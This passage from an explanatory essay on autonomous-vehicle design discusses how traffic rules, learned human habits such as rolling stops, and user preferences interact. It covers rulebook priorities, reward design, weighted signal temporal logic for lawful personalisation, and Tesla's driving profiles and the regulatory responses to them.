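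This is a good reason to settle the order in public. Censi and colleagues say that priorities affecting safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public discussion, not from engineers. Their working system had about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Ranking 200 rules individually means settling up to 19,900 pairs, whereas a dozen groups have only 66.

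### Does a ranking match people's judgment?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) at Motional, another self-driving company, tested whether a strict ranking is too rigid to capture what people regard as good driving. They simulated 92 traffic situations, each with several ways of driving through it. Sixty-five experienced drivers, recruited online, watched videos of two ways at a time and chose the more reasonable one. Between them they judged 1,682 pairs, with several people judging each pair.

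Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these choices. Its rankings matched the crowd's choices on 78.9 percent of the pairs it could compare. It could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because two rules with no ranking between them conflicted or because neither trajectory broke a rule. Helou and colleagues settled those pairs with a small decision tree fitted to the crowd's choices.

They compared this combination with models that learned entirely from the choices. These included logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the violations, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

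| Method | All pairs | Pairs where over 90% of people agreed | Pairs where people split 60–40 or closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% | 57.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% | 60.9% |

For comparison, the median person agreed with the crowd's overall verdict 84.1 percent of the time. Over all pairs, the ranking scored 0.7 points lower than the weighted sum, which is well within the margin of error. It fell further behind on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, where a wrong answer is hardest to excuse.

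In one such pair, for example, the first video showed the car coming much too close to a vehicle on its right. The second showed it straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which broke a higher-ranked rule. All 14 people who judged the pair preferred the slight straying, but the rulebook's ranking made it the worse choice. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data. The designer should be wary of setting that threshold by popularity when the rule protects third parties, because drivers might well vote to excuse rolling through a stop sign at 5 mph.

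The learned models made a worse mistake. When the car had to hit either a vehicle or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, 29 of 34 people preferred that it hit the vehicle. The logistic regression and the random forest both chose hitting the vulnerable road user. About 14 percent of the pairs contained a collision, so the models were trained on plenty of examples. The rulebook could not make this mistake because its highest-priority rule forbade hitting vulnerable road users.

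The study has no direct evidence on rolling stops, because its roads had no stop signs or traffic lights. The weather was always sunny, there were no cyclists, and the videos sometimes left it unclear whether the car had hit anything. People also judged which driving was reasonable, and they may want something different when they are late for work.

### Systems that learn by imitation

Each of the four methods needs a way to measure violations. A large model trained purely by imitation has none, and it copies drivers' rolling stops along with their smooth braking and lane keeping.

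The nuPlan dataset contains more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving from four cities. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found speeding in over 10 percent of its training scenes. In one scene where the recorded driver broke the speed limit, two earlier planners that had learned from such recordings also broke it.

Imitation can make a habit more common in the model than it was among the recorded drivers. Many models, including the one in *Plan-R1*, choose the most likely movement at each step. If 60 percent of the drivers roll through a certain kind of junction, a model that always chooses the most likely movement could roll through it every time.

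One remedy is to select what the model copies. Tesla does this, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), in which the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well" (quoted by the blogger Greenspun, 2023). Human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, scored the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". On his test drive in August 2023, Musk also said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, according to InsideEVs.

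Isaacson doesn't say whether a rolling stop counted as handling a situation well. The longer extract *Cars that learn from humans*, which a Tesla owners' forum reproduced, gives no figure for how often drivers in the training videos stopped at stop signs. The standard of a five-star Uber driver isn't reassuring, because passengers award the stars and pedestrians have no say. A driver who rolls smoothly through an empty junction may well get all five.

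The only stop sign in the extract appears during a test drive in April 2023, when Musk tapped the accelerator because he thought the car was too deferential at a four-way stop. Isaacson describes the tap as an intervention and reports that Musk made the number of miles between interventions the team's main target. If Tesla counted such taps, each one would have lowered the car's score because the car was too cautious, while a rolling stop that the driver liked would not have lowered it. The measure of success could then reintroduce the user's preference, even if the graders had removed every rolling stop from the videos.

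Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* reported in 2023, citing an article by Isaacson, that a US road-safety regulator was studying whether to let self-driving cars imitate human habits that don't strictly follow traffic rules, such as creeping forward at stop signs.

Selection also skews the mix of situations in the remaining data. Suppose an engineer started with 100 recordings from busy junctions and 100 from empty ones, and kept only the full stops. At the rates Feest counted in Berkeley, she would have 78 from the busy junctions and 15 from the empty ones. A model trained on them might learn to stop for the traffic rather than for the sign. To counter this, she would need to collect extra full stops at empty junctions or give more weight to the few she has.

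### Rewarding the rule after imitation

Engineers can also let the model imitate everything and correct it afterwards. In *Plan-R1*, the model first learns to predict the next half-second of movement for every road user, choosing from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements. It then practises in simulation, where a program scores its driving by written rules and no human demonstrates or chooses anything. The score at each step is

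(1 if the car is on the road and has hit nothing, otherwise 0) × (a weighted sum).

The sum gives a weight of 5 to keeping a safe time from a collision, 2 to comfort, 2 to the speed limit and 1 to progress along the route. The first factor works as a gate, since no amount of comfort or progress can make up for a collision in the same step. The speed limit is only a soft term in the sum, so progress can make up for speeding. If speeding lowers the speed-limit score by 0.25, the car loses 0.5 points, which it could recover by raising its progress score from 0.4 to 0.9 or more.

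Training then compares four simulated attempts at the same scene and makes the better ones more likely. The standard technique, called group relative policy optimization, divides each attempt's distance from the group's average by the spread of scores in the group. Tang and colleagues found that this hides rare dangers. In a simplified example, four safe attempts score 0.88, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92. The best is 0.02 above average, and dividing by the small spread gives 1.4. In another scene, three attempts score 0.9 and the fourth ends in a collision and scores 0. The fourth is 0.675 below average, but dividing by the much larger spread gives only −1.7, so a slightly smoother ride affects training nearly as strongly as a crash.

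After the imitation stage, nearly 80 percent of the groups contained no safety violation, so small differences in comfort could dominate the training. Tang and colleagues replaced the spread with one fixed number for all groups. In the example, the crash then counts about 34 times as much as the smoother ride. The table gives their results on one set of test scenes, with scores out of 100.

| Training | Speed limit | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
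|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.57 | 94.83 | 91.64 |
| Then rewards, standard technique | 99.65 | 93.87 | 94.11 |
| Then rewards, fixed scaling | 99.45 | 97.32 | 91.94 |
| Fixed scaling, no speed-limit term | 92.29 | 94.83 | 98.02 |

The rewards removed about five-sixths of the shortfall in speed-limit compliance. With the standard technique, however, the car also collided more, which a designer who checked only speed-limit compliance would have missed. The last row shows that training can worsen compliance with a rule left out of the reward. When Tang and colleagues omitted the speed-limit term, the reward for progress made the car speed more than it had after imitation alone.

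None of the versions included stop signs in the rewards. A car that rolls through an empty junction stays on the road, hits nothing, keeps below the speed limit and makes slightly more progress, so this training would probably strengthen the habit. The obvious repair is to add stop signs to the gate, but the gate works step by step. A collision usually ends the drive, whereas a car crosses a stop line in a moment, and losing half a second's reward may be too small a penalty to change its behaviour. Running a stop sign should therefore forfeit the reward for the whole approach.

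Training also penalises the model for straying far from the imitated driving, which keeps it humanlike, but too strong a penalty preserves the bad habits as well. All the results come from 15-second simulations. A speed-limit score of 99.45 is a large improvement, but the reward only makes the model more likely to obey the limit and doesn't guarantee that it always will. When Tang and colleagues added an existing rule-based program to refine the model's output, the overall score in one set of tests rose from 87.69 to 93.54.

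### Weights that the user sets while driving

Some newer models take the user's preferences as an input, so that she can change them during a drive. Surmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained one model that changes its driving style, without retraining, when the weights for efficiency, comfort, speed and aggressiveness change.

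In the CARLA simulator, the model adapted to changing weights and, according to the abstract, maintained its performance in avoiding collisions and completing routes. A rolling stop at an empty junction would affect neither measure. The abstract mentions no traffic rules and no limits on the weights, so it gives no reason to believe that anything prevents a high weight on speed from causing a violation. Aggressiveness is especially risky to include among the weighted preferences, because it can bring speeding with it, as it did in *MAVERIC*.

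The designer shouldn't make rule-keeping one of the objectives the user can weight. Suppose five weights must add up to 1, and one of them is for obeying traffic rules. Each starts at 0.2. If the user raises the weight on speed to 0.8 and the other four split the rest equally, each of those falls to 0.05. Speed now counts 16 times as much as the rules, though the user never touched the setting for rules and may not know that she changed it.

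If the rule stays off the list and acts as a gate in the training reward, the reward is designed so that no choice of weights can make a violation worthwhile. But a neural network only approximates the behavior that the reward favors, and it may do so badly for combinations of weights that were rare in training, so its output still needs a final check. The check can't replace the training, either. If the model proposes rolling through most stop signs, the program will reject those plans, and the passenger will get a string of abrupt fallback stops. She could then fairly complain about the braking, and she would be strongly tempted to press the accelerator.

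## Learning a user's tastes among lawful ways of driving

Two cars can both stop fully at a sign but feel quite different to the people inside if one brakes early and waits well back from the line while the other brakes late and stops close to it. A designer can forbid rolling stops and still let users choose between these styles, as long as the software that learns their tastes can't also learn to break the rule. Karagulle and colleagues designed a method that learns tastes within this limit, and published the final version in 2024. They write the traffic rule as a formula and let the user's choices adjust only those numbers in it that don't affect which trajectories are lawful.

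### Scoring a rule by its margin

The formulas use signal temporal logic, a language for stating what values a quantity such as speed must take over time. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit at one moment, for example "speed is at most 13 metres per second". The words "and", "or" and "not" combine such statements, and "always" and "eventually" extend them over a period.

Robustness is a number that says by how much a trajectory satisfies a formula (positive) or breaks it (negative). Under a limit of 13 metres per second, a car travelling at 11 has a robustness of 2 and a car travelling at 14 has a robustness of −1. Longer formulas combine these numbers:

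- "*A* and *B*" takes the smaller number, because both parts have to hold.
- "*A* or *B*" takes the larger.
- "Not *A*" reverses the sign.
- "Always *A*" takes the smallest number in the period.
- "Eventually *A*" takes the largest.

Suppose a car travels at 10, 12 and 14 metres per second in three successive seconds, and the speed limit is 13. Its margins are 3, 1 and −1, so "always within the limit" scores −1 and "eventually within the limit" scores 3. A trajectory that scores exactly zero may or may not satisfy the formula, which causes problems at stop signs.

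### Why weights can't change the sign

Ordinary robustness has no place for taste. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore attached a positive weight to each part of a formula and to each moment in time. In the version that Karagulle and colleagues use, each weight multiplies the robustness of its part. If a rule has two parts joined by "and", with robustness *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, the weighted score is

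*r* = min(*w*₁·*ρ*₁, *w*₂·*ρ*₂).

For example, a simplified stop-sign rule counts a car as stopped at 0.5 metres per second or less. The speed score is 0.5 minus the car's lowest speed near the sign. The distance score is the number of metres before the line at which the car reaches that speed. The table compares a full stop close to the line, a lawful near-stop further back, and a roll at Tesla's old ceiling of 2.5 metres per second. The distance weight is always 1.

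| Trajectory | Speed part | Distance part | Score, speed weight 1 | Score, speed weight 5 | Score, speed weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, 0.4 m before the line | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0005 |
| Slows to 0.2 m/s, 2 m before the line | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.0003 |
| Rolls at 2.5 m/s, 1 m before the line | −2 | 1 | −2 | −10 | −0.002 |

Raising the speed weight from 1 to 5 reverses the order of the two lawful trajectories. The roll stays last under every positive weight. Its score is the smaller of two weighted parts, and one of those parts is −2 times a positive weight, so the score is always negative. Both parts of a lawful trajectory are positive here, so its score stays positive.

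The same reasoning works for the rest of the language. "Or" and "eventually" take the largest number, which is positive if at least one of the numbers is, and multiplying by positive weights doesn't alter that. "Not" reverses the sign with or without weights. Since the weights can't change the sign at any step, they can't change the sign of the whole formula's score. Any trajectory that scores above zero without weights will therefore rank above any that scores below zero, whatever weights the model has learned from the user's choices.

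A larger speed weight makes speed matter *less* among the lawful trajectories in the table, because the speed part is then rarely the smaller number. Presenting these weights to users as "importance" would therefore mislead them.

### Fitting the weights to choices

Users choose the trajectory they prefer from each pair and never have to see the weights. The software looks for weights that give the chosen trajectory the higher score in as many pairs as possible. It can limit the search to weights between 0 and 1, because multiplying both weights in the example by ten would multiply every score by ten and leave their order unchanged.

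Karagulle and colleagues tried two ways of searching for weights. Random sampling draws 1,000 sets of weights and keeps the one that reproduces the most choices. The gradient method starts with one set and improves it in small steps, which requires smooth approximations of "smallest" and "largest". Making these smoother helps the search, but the researchers acknowledge that it may compromise the guarantee about signs. That guarantee holds only for the exact formula, so a designer who trains with approximations should use the exact formula to score the final candidates.

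### What happens to a preference for rolling

A rolling stop scores negative and a full stop scores positive under any weights, so no weights can match a user's choice of the rolling stop over the full stop. That comparison counts as a miss whichever weights the software chooses, so it has no effect on the choice, and the software fits the weights to the other comparisons. The driver who picked the rolling stop in 15 of 20 comparisons would produce 15 misses, and the model would not reflect her preference for it. This is safe, but a designer who wants to know how often the system overrules its users must count these misses separately.

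The weights can still change how violations rank against each other. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a car that can reach its goal in time only by crossing a blocked area or leaving its lane. The weights then determine which violation scores less badly.

This matters if, in an emergency, a car uses weights learned from lawful choices. Suppose an icy road leaves two options under the simplified rule: rolling through at 1 metre per second, or stopping 1 metre past the line. With equal weights, rolling through scores −0.5 and stopping late scores −1, so rolling through is better. A speed weight of 5 lowers the score for rolling through to −2.5, which makes stopping late better. A user whose choices produced that weight would have decided between the two options without ever considering them. The designer should set separate weights for emergencies.

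Multiplying each part by its weight makes a heavier part matter more among violations but less among lawful trajectories. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this with a formula that multiplies a broken part by its share of the total weight and a satisfied part by one minus that share, so a heavier part matters more in both cases.

### Rules that require exactly zero

The simplified rule allowed a car to creep at up to 0.5 metres per second. A strict rule requires a speed of exactly zero, which the logic expresses as *v* ≥ 0 and −*v* ≥ 0. The score is the smaller of *v* and −*v*, which is zero for a stationary car and negative for a moving one. Every lawful stop therefore scores zero, and weights cannot rank one above another, because any weight times zero is zero.

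Karagulle and colleagues replace the equation with a yes-or-no signal, worth plus infinity when the speed is zero and minus infinity otherwise. The rule's score is the lowest score among its parts, so when a car stops, its score depends only on the other parts. A car that fails to stop scores minus infinity however well it does on them. As with any yes-or-no measure of a violation, a car that can't stop on ice gets the same score whether it crosses slowly or fast.

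### The first experiment

Eight people aged 25 to 35, three-quarters of them men, compared simulated trajectories in two scenarios. In one, a car approached a stop sign. In the other, it approached a pedestrian on a crossing and could either stop or slow down enough to let her cross. For each scenario, Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 lawful trajectories and made 50 pairs, each with two trajectories different enough for people to tell apart. They trained each model on 35 of a person's choices, tested it on the other 15, and repeated this with ten random splits.

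They compared the weighted formula with a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two classes of examples. The table gives the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over all eight people.

| Model | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradient method | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
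| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With random sampling, the formula did about as well as its competitors. Its lead at the crossing was 2.7 percentage points, which is less than half a question on a 15-question test. People answered the stop-sign questions twice, and every model was less accurate for those who contradicted themselves more, so inconsistency probably limits the scores as much as the choice of model does.

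The models differed much more when they compared a lawful trajectory with a violation. The researchers simulated 100 trajectories that broke the stop-sign rule and paired them with lawful ones. They first trained the models on one participant's 50 lawful pairs, then added 50 pairs in which one trajectory broke the rule. The table shows how often each model preferred the lawful trajectory in pairs it had not seen.

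| Model | Trained on lawful pairs only | Trained with violations added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random sampling | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |

Both competing methods did worse than chance when trained only on lawful pairs. Their inputs included ordinary robustness, whose sign was enough to identify the unlawful trajectory. But robustness was never negative in the training data, so they had no examples from which to learn that its sign mattered.

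The figures for the competitors come from one person, and another participant's choices might have produced much better or worse ones. The formula would score 100 percent whoever took part, because that result follows from the arithmetic. The support vector machine's 100 percent was measured on 50 test pairs, and getting all of them right is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6 percent.

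An ordinary preference model with a final check would also score 100 percent if the check used the same rule. The experiment doesn't compare this design with the weighted formula. Since the models predict users' tastes among lawful options about equally well, the main reason to use the weighted formula is that it puts the rule and the taste in one expression, which other software can use to generate trajectories.

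### Asking fewer questions

Karagulle and colleagues say that fifty comparisons could be overwhelming. A car buyer is likely to have less patience than a volunteer. To address this, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues used active learning in a second 2024 study, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*. In active learning, the software chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

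The software starts with many random sets of weights and treats each as equally likely to describe the user. For every set, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each possible answer, with weighted robustness as the score. After the user answers, the software raises the probability of the sets under which that answer was likely and lowers the probability of the others. It then presents the pair whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the weights the most. A pair that all the likely sets rank the same way would provide very little information.

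For example, suppose only two equally likely sets remain, and they disagree about a pair. The first gives the user's answer a probability of 64 percent, and the second gives it 36 percent. Her answer raises the probability of the first set from 50 to 64 percent. Eight such answers in a row would raise it to 99 percent, the level at which the software stops asking.

In 100 runs with simulated users, the software needed a median of 10 questions in each of two scenarios, compared with 25.5 and 24 when it chose questions at random. A few much longer runs raised the average to 18 in one scenario. These tests favoured the method because the simulated user's true weights were among the candidate sets. With those weights excluded, the chosen weights still matched the simulated user's preferences on 88 and 83 percent of all pairs.

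Eleven people then sat in a driving simulator and watched trajectories that professional racing drivers had recorded. One scenario combined a stop sign with a crossing pedestrian, and the other was overtaking on a highway. Each person answered at most 12 questions per scenario, then three more to check the result. The researchers discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

The learned weights agreed with 94 percent of the answers used to choose them and 79 percent of the check answers. Agreement with the check answers rose to 86 percent when only the cases where the software had reached 99 percent confidence were counted. In three of the four cases where it hadn't, the weights matched at most one check answer. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, and a car could respond to it by asking more questions or keeping its default style.

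The 79 percent figure doesn't show that 12 questions work as well as 35. The check questions compared the model's top-ranked trajectory with its lowest-ranked one, its middle-ranked one and a random one. Most of these comparisons are probably easier than choosing between two arbitrary trajectories. There were also only 63 check answers, so the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

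Some of the learned rankings are puzzling. Two trajectories kept similar distances from the pedestrian, yet the model ranked them second and eleventh for one participant. Karagulle and colleagues take this as a sign that the logic captures subtle differences. But no participant was asked to compare those two, so the gap in rank may also be an accident of the weights.

### Where the guarantee ends

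The guarantee is about ranking, so if every trajectory breaks the rule, the best-ranked one does too. Other software has to generate a lawful trajectory first. Karagulle, Valdez Calderon and Ozay took that step in *4C* by combining pairwise choices with driving demonstrations in software that generates a car's behaviour from a weighted formula. They tested it in synthetic experiments and a small pilot study with people.

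Perception errors can also break the guarantee, because the formula scores the speeds and positions that the car measures. If the car places the stop line two metres too far ahead, a stop one metre past the real line gets a positive score, and the weights preserve the wrong sign. Noise can cause the opposite error. In the second study, a little random noise turned one participant's fourth-favourite trajectory into a violation, which sent it to the bottom of the ranking. A rule that requires a speed of exactly zero is especially sensitive to noise.

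The rule itself also has to be right, and even short formulas are easy to get wrong. In words, the stop rule in the first study requires that

eventually the car is always at rest on the correct side of the sign, and it never reverses.

"Eventually always" means the car must stay at rest until the recording ends. The rule therefore covers only the approach, not whose turn it is, whether anyone is crossing or how the car should set off again.

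The printed formula also seems to need correction. It puts the resting car at *x* − *x*ₛ ≥ 0, where *x*ₛ is the position of the sign. If *x* increases as the car moves forward, as it does in the formula for the pedestrian crossing, this describes a car at or past the sign. Any car that stops also scores zero on the part that forbids reversing, "always *v* ≥ 0", which would make all lawful trajectories tie again. The software did distinguish among them, so the experiment presumably used a slightly different version of the formula.

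The second study allows the car to drive on after a short stop, but its rules also have gaps. The stop-sign rule requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian and to come to rest at some point. The stop can be anywhere, so a car that rolled past the sign and stopped further up the road would satisfy the rule. Karagulle and colleagues describe a speed limit in the overtaking scenario, but the formula doesn't include one. These gaps may not have affected the results, because the researchers chose which trajectories people saw. In a car that generates its own trajectories, an impatient user's weights could favour the behaviour that the formula fails to forbid.

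### Finding better weights

Random sampling may miss the weights that fit a person best. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, developed a search that can find the best fit and prove it, given enough time. The main obstacle is that weights multiply one another when one part of a rule sits inside another. Logarithms turn these products into sums, which standard optimisation software can handle:

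log(*w*·*ρ*) = log *w* + log *ρ*.

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the method first removes every part whose sign differs from that of the whole formula. Removing these parts doesn't change the score, because they can't determine it. For trajectories that break the rule, the method uses the absolute values of the negative numbers.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot and on Formula 1 races, not on car passengers. They learned weights from the results of three past races at Monza, then used those weights to rank the drivers in the 2025 race from data recorded during it. Among cars that finished, the new search ordered 92.9 percent of pairs correctly in the training races, while random sampling averaged 86.7 percent. In the 2025 race, the search scored 81.7 percent and random sampling 82.5 percent. With the cars that failed to finish included, the 2025 scores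 were 85.3 percent for the search and 78.8 percent for random sampling, but random sampling's results varied by about 10 points between attempts. The search also had a four-hour limit, so its training result may not have been the best possible.

Leaving something important out of the formula did more damage. When the researchers removed lap times and included the cars that failed to finish, the new search scored 90.2 percent in training but only 64.7 percent in the 2025 race. A designer unhappy with a model of someone's taste should therefore check what the formula measures before seeking a better search. Karagulle and colleagues also acknowledge that writing the formulas takes expertise.

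*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses the same kind of data but learns an automaton, a model with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, to represent preferences over formulas. If users' choices can decide which formulas matter more, a designer has to keep the safety rule out of that comparison.

### Tastes that no weights can express

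The software may be unable to learn some tastes, however many questions it asks. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) studied which rankings a weighted formula can produce. In one example, a rule with two parts ranks four lawful trajectories. Of the 24 possible orders, they list 7 that some choice of weights can produce. With the numbers they give, the correct count appears to be 6, because two pairs of trajectories swap places at the same ratio of the weights. A user who prefers an order that no weights can produce would get a model that misrepresents her.

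The designer can fix this by joining the rule to a copy of itself with "or". The meaning stays the same, since "stop or stop" forbids exactly what "stop" forbids, but the copy has its own weights, and the longer formula can produce all 24 orders. The designer can therefore accommodate more tastes without changing which trajectories are lawful. Joining the copy with "and" adds just as many weights but produces no new orders.

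For a robot that had to visit several areas in turn, the researchers could not confirm that a realistic formula could produce every ranking of 12 trajectories. It may still be possible, because their test can miss formulas that would work. They think the test probably fell short because several trajectories were nearly identical, in which case a passenger might not notice the difference.

They also calculate how much the safety guarantee restricts the rankings. Suppose a set contains three lawful trajectories and two violations, none of which scores exactly zero. Five trajectories have 120 possible orders, but the weights can arrange the lawful ones in at most 6 ways and the violations in at most 2, which leaves at most 12 orders. The other 108 all rank a violation above a lawful trajectory.

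## Choosing which driving settings to offer users

A settings menu can undo a designer's work to keep a car within the law. If the menu includes "drive 10 percent over the limit", the owner can make the car speed without having to train it to, even if the designer trained the model only on lawful choices and proved that it ranks every violation last.

### Sorting the settings

Designers can offer the full range of settings that don't conflict with a safety rule. For example, a user can choose a scenic route, gentle braking or a longer gap to the car ahead without adding to anyone's risk. Gentle braking has to switch off in an emergency, but designers can still offer it.

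Traffic rules leave a range of lawful choices for speed, following distance and lane changes, and the user's preference can decide among them. Rolling stops, running red lights and passing stopped school buses are illegal, so designers should not offer them as settings, even with strict limits. Tesla attached seven conditions to the rolling-stop function it recalled in 2022, but every rolling stop was still illegal.

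| Setting | What the user may choose | Where the choice ends |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Motorways or side roads, tolls, scenery | Closed and restricted roads |
| Smoothness | How gently the car brakes and turns | Emergencies |
| Following distance | Any gap above the minimum | The minimum safe gap |
| Speed | Any reasonable speed up to the limit | The posted limit, or less in bad conditions |
| Lane changes | How much time a change must save to be worth making | A safe gap in the next lane |
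| Stop signs | How gently to stop and how briskly to set off | A full stop |

Any speed margin above zero allows the car to break the speed limit, so it should be treated like the rolling stop unless someone can justify an exception. This holds even though the user picks the margin on the same sort of slider as the speed setting. European regulators spent much of 2026 arguing about whether an exception can be justified.

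### Setting the bound

For speed, the designer can write the bound into the target that the planner aims for:

target speed = min(preferred speed, speed that suits the conditions, (1 + *m*) × posted limit).

Here *m* is the speed margin, which is zero unless the designer has a reason to raise it. The user's preference can lower the target speed but never raise it above either of the other two terms. For following distance, the car instead keeps the larger of the preferred and minimum gaps. Where the law requires only a "safe" distance, the designer has to choose the minimum. A common rule of thumb is two seconds, or about 56 metres at 100 km/h.

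The designer should test the whole trajectory that a user's settings produce, because limiting each slider's range separately isn't enough. Suppose a user keeps a two-second gap to the car ahead and likes frequent lane changes. Her car could respect both settings and still pull in half a second ahead of someone in the next lane.

She should also base the bound on the safety rule, not on what most users choose. If the speed slider stops at the average driver's speed, it will permit speeding wherever the average driver speeds.

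Misread signs complicate this. If the car reads 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 80, it will drive too slowly, and the driver needs some way to speed it up. A speed margin is a poor way to correct this factual error, since a 50 percent margin would let the car reach only 75 km/h and a 10 percent margin only 55. A control that lets her enter the correct limit for that stretch of road would fix the problem. Some drivers would enter a false limit, so the car should stop using the entered limit at the next sign and keep a record of the entry.

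Finally, the designer should offer separate settings for unrelated preferences. Tesla's 2021 Average profile combined rolling stops with a medium following distance, so nobody could tell from an owner's choice of profile which of the two they wanted.

### Tesla's profiles since October 2025

Tesla continued to bundle speed and lane behavior in October 2025, when it released FSD version 14.1.2 with two new driving profiles. According to the release notes quoted in The Autopian's *Tesla’s FSD ‘Mad Max Mode’ Will Ignore Speed Limits, Sense*, Sloth drives more slowly than Chill and chooses lanes more conservatively, while Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often. US owners now had five profiles, with Standard in the middle. Just Auto describes them as ranging from driving under the limit to exceeding it most aggressively.

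According to the same notes, the car would base its speed on "a mix of driver profile, speed limit, and surrounding traffic", and more assertive profiles would have a higher maximum speed. On that description, the posted limit is one of three factors, much like a soft penalty in a weighted sum, and a sufficiently assertive profile can outweigh it.

In a video by Sawyer Merritt, a popular Tesla commentator, the profile took his car to 82 mph in a 55 mph zone while the car's screen displayed the limit. That is 49 percent over the limit, and The Autopian put the fine for it in one California county at $486. The video shows that the software had no hard limit near 55 mph, though a single video can't show how often the profile drives like this.

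Tesla promoted its "Mad Max" profile to people in a hurry by reposting a message that ended "If you are running late, this is the mode for you" (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, Reuters).

There is less evidence about stop signs. Tesla's 2021 menu mentioned rolling stops, but the notes quoted for version 14.1.2 mention only speed and lane choice, so an owner can't tell from them whether a faster profile also changes how the car stops. A clip of one rolled stop wouldn't show this either, because the same car might also roll through stops in Chill.

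NHTSA was already investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD when it asked Tesla for more information about Mad Max. Shepardson reported that the agency also said the human driver is fully responsible for driving and obeying traffic laws.

### The setting that Tesla took away

Owners could once set the highest speed at which FSD would drive. Tesla removed this setting, called Max Speed, from cars with AI4, its newer onboard computer, and Teslarati described the profiles as the replacement. The October 2025 release notes tie the maximum speed to the profile, so the setting probably disappeared with that generation of the software. It had certainly gone by mid-June 2026, when Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* asked Tesla to bring it back. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal of a cap on speeding to July 2026, which is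 too late for Max Speed on AI4 cars, but SlashGear may have meant a related control or a later change to other cars.

Removing the speed cap overruled users who wanted to obey the law. A driver who wants to travel at the limit but never above it now has no setting that guarantees this. She can choose Sloth and travel more slowly than she wants, or watch the speed and take over when it climbs too high. Teslarati, an enthusiasts' site, reports that many US drivers have asked for the cap to stop or reduce speeding, but the site can't measure how many.

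In most conflicts described so far, the designer has to decide whether to stop a user from breaking a safety rule. Here the system breaks a rule that the user wants to follow. The only other people who benefit are drivers behind her who want to speed. A maximum-speed setting is easy for a designer to provide, and it is one of the hardest settings to justify removing.

### Can a driver be responsible for a profile?

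U.S. law is fairly clear that drivers are still responsible for operating their cars safely when they use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed FSD, but the police replied that he was still legally responsible, according to SlashGear.

Whether this is fair depends on what the driver chose. Cruise control lets her set the speed, but with a profile, as The Autopian points out, she picks a word and the software picks the speed. On her first drive in Hurry, she can't know whether the car will go 58 or 70 in a 55 mph zone. But if the screen has shown 70 for ten seconds and she does nothing, she has accepted that speed about as clearly as if she had typed it in.

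That reasoning works for violations that last long enough for the driver to notice and correct, but it works badly for a rolling stop, which is over in a second or two. By the time she realises that the car isn't going to stop, it has crossed the line. She can be held responsible for choosing the profile only if she knew that it makes the car roll through stop signs, and the designer decides whether to tell her.

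Supervising the system is also harder than it sounds. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, identified the driver's monitoring and intervention as the main way Tesla's system manages risk. But because the system sometimes reacts faster than a person can, the driver has to anticipate its mistakes. If her hands are off the wheel, she must also take hold of it first, possibly while the system is turning it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, objects in its *Briefing* that such cars appear to drive themselves yet need a human to supervise them perfectly.

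The driver's responsibility also doesn't remove the designer's. In 2022, NHTSA treated the rolling-stop function as Tesla's defect, even though a driver who had switched it on could get a ticket for a rolling stop. In its reply about Mad Max, NHTSA described the driver's duty but didn't say whether the profile is also a defect. The Autopian suggests that the driver may be more of an accomplice, since Tesla's engineers gave the car the speed limit and chose not to make the car obey it.

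Preventing a crash matters more to a pedestrian than who is held liable afterwards. Legal responsibility prevents crashes only if drivers expect a penalty and have a convenient way to comply. Removing the speed cap made compliance less convenient. Teslarati argues for restoring the cap on similar grounds, because a driver who had set the speed herself could not dispute a ticket.

A driver who picks a driving profile can be responsible for what the car does, but only for what she could foresee and had time to stop. A designer who wants to rely on the driver's responsibility should show the speed each profile will produce on the current road, ask for separate confirmation before the car exceeds the speed limit, and always offer a setting that obeys the limit.

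### What the UN regulations require

Europe checks cars before they go on sale, whereas US manufacturers certify their own. Two United Nations regulations matter most for speed.

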